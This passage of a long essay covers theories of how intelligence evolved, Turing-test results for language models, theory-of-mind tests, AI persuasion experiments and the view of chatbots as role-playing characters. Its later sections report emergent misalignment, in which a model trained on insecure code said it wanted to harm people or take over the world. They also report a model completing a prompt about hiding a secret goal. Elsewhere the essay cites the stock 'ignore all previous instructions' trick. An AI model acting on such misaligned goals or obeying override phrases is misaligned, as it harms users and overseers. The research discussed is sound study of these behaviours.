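Humphrey recognised that if his hypothesis was right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. He thought wolves and orangutans might be exceptions, with wolves less intelligent than their social lives would predict and orangutans more so, and he complained that there was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. Dunbar measured social complexity by group size, and intelligence by the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. He found that primates living in larger groups had relatively larger neocortices, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference.

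DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared over 140 species, allowing for body size and how closely the species are related. Diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. KPBS (2017), an American broadcaster, reports that fruit-eaters had 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters. It gives the example of howler and spider monkeys, which live in the same South American forests in groups of about ten. Howler monkeys eat leaves all day, while spider monkeys look for ripe fruit and have larger brains.

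DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* gives two possible reasons for a link between eating fruit and having a large brain. Fruit grows in scattered places at particular times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought. It also provides more energy than leaves, which helps an animal sustain a large brain. Only the first reason competes with Humphrey's explanation. If fruit only supplies the energy, the animal must still need a large brain for something, and that could be social life.

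Scientists disagreed about how much the study weakened the social brain hypothesis. Robert Martin, a biological anthropologist, told Scientific American that the study "effectively eliminates that theory". Dunbar replied in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* that diet and social life are complementary explanations, and that the team should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain.

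His second point matters a great deal. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested every combination of six possible explanations, including fruit and the number of females in a group, on data from 40 species. For whole-brain size, fruit had a statistically significant effect in 26 of the 32 combinations that included it, and the number of females in only 4 of its 32. For neocortex size, the number of females had a significant effect in all 32 and fruit in none. The choice of data also matters, because DeCasien's result for fruit lost its significance when Wartel and colleagues pooled figures from several sources, and group size became significant when they used different brain measurements.

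Wartel and colleagues also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the human group size of about 150 that Dunbar predicted from the size of our neocortex. They got 22, but the uncertainty ranged from almost zero to about 310 million, so neither figure is a useful estimate. They conclude that the evidence doesn't justify singling out any of the hypotheses they examined.

Later work makes a purely dietary or purely social explanation look unlikely. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, studied 128 species with a method that accounts for how long each lineage has had its present way of life. A shift to eating leaves was associated with relatively smaller brains, and a shift to more complex social systems with relatively larger ones. But group size, Dunbar's own measure, had a slightly negative effect. *Why big brains?*, another reanalysis,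 included diet in all its best models and also found a link between brain volume and two measures of social life.

Even researchers who think intelligence has a social origin don't claim that it is a purely social ability. After reviewing 44 published analyses, Shultz and Dunbar still think that group living came first and that clever foraging was a later benefit. Yet they describe much of primate cognition as general, because animals use the same causal reasoning and self-control to manage companions and to find food. Social pressure could therefore have selected for an ability that doesn't work in a specifically social way.

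### Catching cheats

Another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task, provides a different kind of evidence. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

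The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but the 4 cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets the puzzle right.

In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a drinking-age version of the task. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and each of four cards showed either what a person was drinking or how old they were. About three-quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two versions have the same "if... then" form, so skill with that form can't explain the difference.

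The students could have relied on their experience of bars, so the psychologist Leda Cosmides invented unfamiliar rules, such as one in a fictional tribe that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Most people still got these right. In 1989 she also reported a test with the rule reversed, so that a man with a tattoo must eat cassava root. The logically correct answer was now to check the man with a tattoo and the man who wasn't eating cassava. Most people instead checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is how to catch somebody taking a benefit without having earned it. Cosmides concluded that the mind has a specialised procedure for detecting cheats, which would mean that people solve the drinking problem with a social skill rather than with logic.

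Critics found that people also do well with rules that nobody can cheat on, such as one requiring gloves for cleaning up spilt blood. Cosmides and her colleagues answered that we have a separate procedure for avoiding danger. They cited a brain-injured patient, R.M., who solved 70 per cent of the problems about precautions but only 39 per cent of those about social exchange. The difference is striking, but it comes from one person with extensive injuries.

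Other critics, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto, argued in 1995 for a simpler explanation, that people solve the task when the story makes them think of the case that would break the rule. They greatly improved performance with rules that had nothing to do with cheating. The drinking version also differs from the card version because people take its rule for granted and look for who might be breaking it, rather than testing whether the rule is true.

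The selection task is therefore good evidence that most people don't apply logical rules consistently across subjects. It is weaker evidence for a specialised cheat detector, and weaker still for the claim that all reasoning grew out of one. A few people solve the abstract version, which involves no cheating.

### Reasoning as argument

Cheat detection would account for only a small part of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue more broadly that reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them and are vulnerable to misinformation, so speakers benefit from being able to give reasons and listeners from being able to judge them.

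The theory explains some apparent defects of human thought. People look for evidence in favour of what they already believe and neglect evidence against it. This habit hinders someone trying to find the truth alone, but it helps them prepare one side of a debate. According to Mercier and Sperber, people also tend to choose what they can easily justify, even when another choice would be better.

If the theory is right, people should reason better when they argue with each other. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract selection task to students. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If 9 per cent of students can solve the task alone, only about 40 per cent of the groups should have included such a student. So discussion probably did more than spread an answer that somebody already had, though working in a group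 may also have made students try harder.

Part of Mercier and Sperber's evidence, research in which people distinguished good arguments from bad ones, is weaker than it looks. According to a commentary published alongside Weber and Johnson's *Query theory*, this research is circular because the researchers had no independent standard of quality and chose the "good" arguments by testing which ones people found persuasive.

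Even if reasoning began as argument, people may have later adapted it to private thought. The theory also depends on something that is not social. Giving reasons would be pointless if listeners accepted good and bad ones equally, so they must respond at least partly to whether a conclusion follows, which doesn't depend on who is listening. A valid proof stays valid even if nobody finds it convincing, and a machine could check it without having anyone to persuade.

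### Do the abilities come apart?

Three kinds of evidence suggest that social understanding and abstract reasoning are at least partly separate in adults. If social understanding were the core of abstract reasoning, it should be hard to find adults in whom one works without the other.

In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. Brain scans show that the areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences respond little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do sums, play chess and work out what another person believes. This is strong evidence that adults can reason without using language. But these people learned arithmetic before they lost their language, so their cases don't show that anyone could learn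 it without language. Social life also involves more than language, since these patients could still work out what others believed.

In 2013, Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned the brains of 45 students working on problems about people's thoughts and feelings or about physical mechanisms. Social problems increased activity in one network of brain areas and reduced it in another to below its resting level, while physical problems did the reverse. This makes it unlikely that we understand machines with the same process we use to understand people. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because one ancestral ability could have split into two that now compete. Working out how a mechanism moves also differs from doing logic or mathematics.

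In a study published in 2007, Michelle Dawson and colleagues gave 38 autistic children two intelligence tests. One was Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that the commenter in the 2015 exchange had described, and the other was the Wechsler scales, which include questions about vocabulary and social situations. On average, the children scored about 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, while non-autistic children showed no such gap. Evidently, people can have difficulty with social life without having difficulty with abstract reasoning. But autistic people don't lack social cognition, and these children had grown up learning from others. The study also did not measure how well each child understood people.

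These findings count against the claim that reasoning still consists of social thinking applied to other topics. They do not refute the weaker claim that reasoning had a social origin, since abilities that are separate in adults may have a common history.

### The lone optimiser

According to the cultural version of the human-like view, people are powerful because they cooperate and inherit what earlier generations learned, so measuring how well one agent achieves its goals misses the main source of human success. This version doesn't depend on claims about modules or networks in the brain.

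Patel (2026) makes a version of this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He writes that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. But powerful people mostly get their way because others trust them or accept their authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

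The example of Stalin counts against the one-sentence definition but not against the more careful ones, which allow somebody to have great power and ordinary intelligence. Legg and Hutter average an agent's success over all computable environments, and in nearly all of those Stalin would have no party or police to command. Yudkowsky divides an agent's optimisation power by the resources it uses, and an obedient state is an enormous resource.

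Much of what we credit to a clever individual, though, belongs to a society. Even Crusoe arrived on his island knowing things that other people had taught him. A defender of the optimisation view can correctly reply that a laboratory or a company also fits the definition of an optimisation process, and that we can measure its optimisation power. But a score for the whole laboratory won't explain why its members share results or believe one another, which may be what anyone trying to improve the laboratory most needs to know.

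In a different reply, a reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that one AI might run as thousands of nearly identical copies, combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and pursue shared goals together. Machines could then cooperate too, perhaps with less of the conflict that Shultz and Dunbar describe in primate groups. But such copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason best when somebody disagrees with them, a thousand copies of one reasoner might gain less from discussion than six students do.

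### Is there another route?

If further research showed that Humphrey was entirely right, and our ancestors became able to reason only because of social life, that would explain how humans came to have the ability. We could draw conclusions about other minds from this only if no other process could produce the ability, and nothing in the evolutionary evidence shows that. Primates are all related and nearly all social, so comparing them can't show what a solitary species or a designed machine could achieve.

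Machines provide some evidence that abstract reasoning can also arise without social life. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. It did this by applying rules of inference, although it had not evolved in a group and had no one to persuade.

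A defender of the social view could reply that Newell, Simon and Shaw were social animals, and that the rules they gave the program came from centuries of argument between people. That is correct, and something similar is true of every machine so far. But it doesn't follow that the program had to understand people to prove theorems, any more than a clock must understand appointments to keep time. The argument from social origins is more plausible for a machine meant to hold a conversation, because people are then part of the problem it has to solve.

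## Must a machine be human-like to hold a conversation?

The first commenter in the 2015 exchange predicted that an optimiser would never become a "conversation machine" unless somebody put the human features back. Philosophers and cognitive scientists had long defended similar predictions, though some thought the machine needed a human life or body and others thought it needed human beliefs or intentions. Language models have since made parts of these arguments testable.

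A machine can hold a conversation without passing for a person. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form is conversing with it, even though they know it is a machine. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), Clark, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 university students and staff, a few years before chatbots built on language models became popular. The interviewees said that people talk both to get things done and to build relationships. They valued trust, humour and attentive listening in other people, but described the same qualities in talking machines almost entirely in practical terms. They doubted that anyone needed a bond with what they saw as a tool. A machine could meet those expectations without seeming human, so an argument that machines can't pass for people may not apply to most everyday conversation.

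### Rating a breakfast cereal

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass Turing's test against a clever enough interrogator. One of his questions asks the player to rate "Flugblogs", from 0 to 10, as a name for a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal. No encyclopaedia contains the answer, but most English speakers would probably give a low rating, perhaps because the word sounds a little like "ugly" and "blobs". Another question asks the player to rate the same word as a name for big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water, and here the rating might be higher.

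Before the game, French's interrogator asks a sample of people a list of such questions and records their usual answers. She then asks both players the same questions and compares their ratings with the sample's. Suppose the sample rates "Flugblogs" 2 as a name for a cereal and 7 as a name for footwear. A player who answers 5 and 5 has revealed little, because neither question has a correct answer and people differ. But over fifty questions, a machine without our associations would be further from the human average than most people are.

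French thought the ratings depend on countless unconscious associations that people acquire over a lifetime of eating, talking and handling things. Programmers could not write these associations down, because nobody is aware of most of them. He concluded that a machine would have to live much as we do to have them.

He did not conclude that a machine without them would be unintelligent. Like Russell and Norvig, he compared intelligence to flight. He argued that Turing's test could detect only human intelligence, just as a flying test that only seagulls could pass would fail an aeroplane. He therefore agreed with the human-like view about what it takes to pass for a person, but not about what intelligence is.

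### Bodies, beliefs and intentions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought machines would have trouble with ordinary remarks as well as trick questions. He argued from the 1960s onwards that understanding language requires practical know-how that people never put into words. To understand what a chair is, for example, we have to know about sitting, tables and getting tired, and we know about these because we have bodies of a certain shape. Dreyfus wrote that if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would not be things for sitting on.

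Programmers at the time tried to supply this background as a list of facts. Dreyfus objected that each fact needs further facts to say when it applies. "People sit on chairs" doesn't apply to a chair in a museum case or a doll's house, and nobody can list all the exceptions. He was right about the programs he criticised, since no list of handwritten facts produced a machine that could talk about whatever came up. But his objection doesn't show that the know-how must come from a body, because a neural network doesn't store what it learns as a list of stated facts either, and it might pick up much of the background from text.

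Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, argued that we can understand a speaker only if we share most of our beliefs with them. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend has either misjudged the position of the mast or uses "yawl" to mean what you call a ketch. You can weigh up these explanations only because you assume the two of you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat, that it floats and that it has masts. If you didn't assume this, your friend's words could mean anything.

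Davidson required less of a machine than French or Dreyfus did. A speaker who shares our beliefs about boats needs concepts roughly like ours, but might have reached those beliefs by a very different process and want very different things. But Davidson thought that typed answers alone could never show that a machine means anything by its words, because Turing's interrogator can't see how those words are connected to the things they are supposed to be about, as you can when you and your friend are both looking at the boat.

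Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in 2019 that no computer could pass Turing's test. They thought human dialogue varies too much for any mathematical model to master, except in narrow settings. The meaning of a remark depends on who makes it, what came before and what the speakers are trying to do, and people keep inventing new ways of talking. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that a machine would need a human-like personality and intentions, which nobody knew how to build.

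The argument from variety is hard to accept as it stands, because people also learn to talk from a limited number of past conversations and still cope with new ones. If a limited sample is enough for people, it can't be what stops a machine. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains don't learn as computers do, but they would have to show that the difference matters for dialogue.

### ELIZA and the lookup table

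A very simple program can seem human for a while. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words around it. If somebody typed "I am worried about my brother", a rule for "I am" could change "my" to "your" and produce "How long have you been worried about your brother?" When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Nothing in the program represented brothers or worry, but Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human.

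ELIZA's script worked partly because a therapist can answer a question with another question and doesn't have to know anything about the subject. ELIZA would do poorly if an interrogator asked for its opinion on something, such as breakfast cereals.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could hold a conversation without thinking like a human. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation short enough to fit into a Turing test. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far, and prints its next line. The programmers did all the thinking in advance, and Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, we can't infer from a conversation alone what process produced it.

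Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the interrogator can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn. After four messages the programmers need replies to 10²⁴ different conversations, and after eleven to 10⁶⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the earth. One of the language models that have since taken Turing's test has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 4 × 10¹¹. That is much too few to store a reply for every conversation, so the model cannot be a plain lookup table and must produce its replies in some more compact way. That process could still be quite unlike a human one.

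### Turing's game with language models

Language models first passed a standard version of the Turing test in experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen made public in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results for 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research platform. Each game followed Turing's format, with the interrogator messaging a person and a machine at the same time, and lasted up to five minutes. Participants took turns as the interrogator and the human player, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

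Some of the models received only a basic prompt, or set of instructions, to take part in a Turing test and convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and details of the game. Others received a prompt that also described a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA took part for comparison. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the person.

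| System | Students | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Random guessing would mistake the machine for the person half the time, so interrogators did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with the persona. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators had correctly identified older models more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen then ran another 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person in 59 per cent of its games and Llama in 56 per cent, both with the persona, but ELIZA in only 17 per cent.

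The interrogators could only compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines talk, so a machine could seem more human-like than a human. Some of them judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many real people did, so its result depended on their expectations as well as on the model.

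The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing any of the numbers in its network. Whether a model's output is human-like, at least in the sense of seeming like a particular sort of person, can therefore depend on its instructions. In an interview quoted in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what would make them appear so.

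A later model seems to have managed both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for a Turing test in Finnish. The model described a student or working adult who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. The researchers expected the judges to recognise the machine, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

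The sample is too small to show that Finns can't tell the model from a human. Even if judges were right 65 per cent of the time, this few games would probably not produce a significant result. The researchers also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, so that judges could not identify it by length. In 23 exchanges the judges mentioned colloquial language, always as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 of these and wrong in 15. They had underestimated how well the model could write everyday Finnish.

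Success also depends on the setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous three-minute chats in groups of four. Everyone, including the models, then had to say who was human. The paper reports that participants sometimes mistook models for people, but human traits remained recognisable, though not reliably.

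### What the tests leave standing

These results count heavily against Landgrebe and Smith, because models did what they had said no computer could do, though only for fifteen minutes and with untrained interrogators. They are weaker evidence against French, because no interrogator in Jones and Bergen's experiments was as well prepared as the one he describes. A trained interrogator with fifty questions about Flugblogs might still identify the machine. In 61 per cent of games the interrogators made small talk, and in half they asked about things like opinions and feelings. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the player to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model abandon its role.

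The evidence for Dreyfus's view is mixed. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts, yet could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Dreyfus would predict roughly this result, but we would also expect it if climbers write less about fear than about equipment and routes. In that case, more text would help and the model would not need a body.

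French's argument is even stronger when a machine imitates one particular person, whose associations come from a single life. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it chat with that researcher's friends and colleagues. The interrogators chose the model over a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the model in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a similar project in which such imitations worked far better on strangers than on people who knew the target. Perhaps people who know somebody well can ask, without preparing, the kind of question that French's interrogator had to plan.

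### Where will Maxi look?

To hold a conversation, a speaker has to keep track of what the other person believes. Psychologists test this in children with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. Children hearing the story have to say where Maxi will look for it. They begin to answer correctly between about four and six years old, when they can separate what Maxi believes from what they know.

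The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written stories of this kind. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites his finding that GPT-3.5 got 93 per cent right, about as well as a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later version of his study, in which GPT-4, a stronger model, did only about as well as a six-year-old. The age was lower because Kosinski had made the test stricter, giving a model credit for a story only if it also answered correctly on matching versions in which nobody held a false belief. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the later version, so that the models could not have memorised them.

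The stricter marking answers a common objection, that models only recognise the surface pattern of a familiar test. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman supported this objection by making small changes to the test stories. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so somebody who reads the label without looking inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had misled them.

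Models have improved a great deal since then. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and did better than them at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) looks at newer models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their written reasoning sometimes identified a story as a classic false-belief test, so they could have been supplying the textbook answer. The paper questions this explanation, because recognising that one test would not explain why the models also improved on other kinds of mind-reading task. That is a fair point, though the other tasks may also have familiar patterns.

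The improvement has limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that leading models match people on many of these tests but calls their performance brittle, because simple changes can upset it. Accuracy also falls when a question adds another layer of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* warns that neatly structured tasks may make the models' social reasoning look more robust than it is.

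Using a pattern may not be cheating. A child who relies on the rule that people look for things where they last saw them will pass Maxi's test, and some psychologists think adults understand one another largely by such rules. GPT-3.5 had trouble with the transparent bag because its pattern left out what the person could see. If a model's patterns covered nearly every case that comes up in conversation, it could talk to people about their beliefs whether or not it worked as we do. The tests suggest that current models cover many of these cases but not all.

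### Out-arguing the debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Persuasion might seem to require more human-likeness than small talk, because the speaker has to change another person's mind.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how many points each group of persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

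| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
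| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, when the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, none of the 275 people did better than the AI average.

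In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable lasting effect on donations.

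The AI's advantage in the policy discussions seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than people do. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People rated this version 7.5 points higher for human-likeness, but it was about 4 points less persuasive. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

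The AI may have won largely by supplying more material than anyone could type, so the experiments are not good evidence that it understood people better than the debaters did. They do show that a machine can be very effective in conversation without imitating how people converse, and that making it more human-like can make it less effective.

### A record instead of a life

Defenders of the human-like view can reasonably reply that language models did become human-like, because developers trained them on human text, and that this training supplied what French and Dreyfus said was missing. French himself wrote in 2012 that enormous stores of recorded human experience, together with better methods of processing them, might bring Turing's test back into use. If people have written about ugly things and blobs in unappetising contexts millions of times, a network that predicts text could learn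 that Flugblogs is a bad name for a cereal without ever eating.

The reply is right about where the likeness came from, since the models that passed these tests all learned from human writing. Their success therefore does not show that a machine could learn to converse without such writing. The first commenter was also partly right, because people did put human features into the models, though by training rather than by hand.

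But making this reply also means giving up much of the original argument. French said that the machine must have experienced the world as we do, and Dreyfus said that it needed a body. If a written record is enough, neither is necessary. People also learn from others about things they can't experience. Somebody blind from birth can know that orange is more like red than like blue, and can talk sensibly about the colours of a sunset. Pothos and Widdows consider most chatbots about as competent as people at using language. They think the main things chatbots still lack are a body and, apparently, self-awareness, and they connect these with achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories.

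How human-like a machine must be to hold a conversation depends on what "human-like" means. Its output must be somewhat human-like, because people have to be able to follow what it writes. Passing for a person requires much more, including slang and gaps in knowledge, but the AI persuaders did very well with messages that no human could have typed so quickly.

Davidson's argument suggests that conversation also requires concepts that roughly match ours. A machine that used "wolf" as if wolves were a kind of fire engine could not discuss animals for long. The models use most words much as we do, but we can't tell from their answers alone whether they use similar concepts internally.

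No one has shown that a machine needs a human-like process to hold a conversation. The models could have passed the test using many different processes, and we can't tell from the result which one a model uses.

Human-like motives look even less necessary, at least for short conversations. GPT-4.5 could play an introverted young person without having grown up as one, and different instructions would have made the same network play someone else. The performance was enough for the interrogators, though Landgrebe and Smith might say it only imitated a personality. Lasting motives could matter more in a friendship, where people expect a friend to remember their troubles and care how things turned out. Clark and colleagues' interviewees said friends build trust and shared memories over years, whereas the longest game in any of these tests took 100 minutes.

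## How human-like are language models on the inside?

Very different processes could produce the same conversation, so researchers have to look inside a language model to learn how it produces its answers. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into new ones. Researchers can record these activations, find patterns that go with a topic or a kind of behaviour, and alter a pattern to see how the output changes. Such experiments have found many concepts like ours, along with some calculations that few people would do the same way, but it is harder to learn about a model's motives from these experiments.

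### One network, many characters

Language models learn from text written by all kinds of people, and identifying the writer makes it easier to predict what comes next. In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that we should therefore think of a language model as a simulator. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without sharing the people's goals. Similarly, a model can produce a cruel character's words without being cruel itself.

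Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, wanted a way to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about chatbots without taking them literally. They suggested that a chatbot plays a character, so we can talk about what the character wants. They thought a language model was more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a scripted part, because many characters fit the conversation at any moment and each new sentence rules some of them out.

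Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, and a person asks yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Someone who had thought of a teapot at the start would say "teapot" both times. The example shows that a model can talk as if it had made a choice when it hasn't. This isn't a limit on every chatbot because, as they point out, a developer could let the model record its choice in hidden notes.

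Shanahan and colleagues, writing mainly about base models, concluded that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends this idea to finished assistants, which are base models trained further. If this further training mostly refines a character the network can already play, called the Assistant, then each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. We can then predict an example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. The Assistant should become more like that character.

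### Bad code and bad character

This way of thinking explains a surprising result that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training in one narrow bad habit makes the model misbehave much more broadly.

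Insecure code and world domination have little in common, but a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. If the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, they suggest that it is malicious, and a malicious character will behave badly in other conversations too.

A variation on the experiment, in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code, provides stronger support. Writing the code is then no longer a sign of malice, and a model trained on these examples does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully. Since the code is the same in both versions, the code alone can't explain the misbehaviour.

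The account also covers stranger cases. After being trained to use archaic names for birds, a model wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. In another study, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

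These results support the account's predictions about the direction of a change, but its predictions about the size are much vaguer. Most of the answers from Betley's model were still normal, and we cannot use the persona selection model to calculate how many bad examples it takes to corrupt a character.

### What would count against it?

According to Marks and colleagues, behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person or fictional character would be evidence against their account. Some behaviour looks like this. For example, models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private notes that this was correct, answered no, and then corrected itself.

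Marks and colleagues reply with an analogy. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would be like evidence against their account, because the text would then have a purpose unrelated to portraying the character. They think the models' odd mistakes are more like those of an author who doesn't know the right temperature.

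This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, since its defenders can blame almost any odd behaviour on a lack of skill. To make the account testable, they would need to add that such mistakes should become rarer as models improve and should not consistently lead to any particular result.

Other mistakes, in which models talk as if they were human, are hard to explain without the account. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Developers had no obvious reason to reward such claims, but the network would naturally produce them if it draws on human characters to work out what the Assistant would say.

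The characters a model plays can resemble the machines people have imagined as well as people. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private notes with an unfinished sentence about the need to hide its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard example of an AI's goal in stories about AI taking over the world.

### Traits as directions

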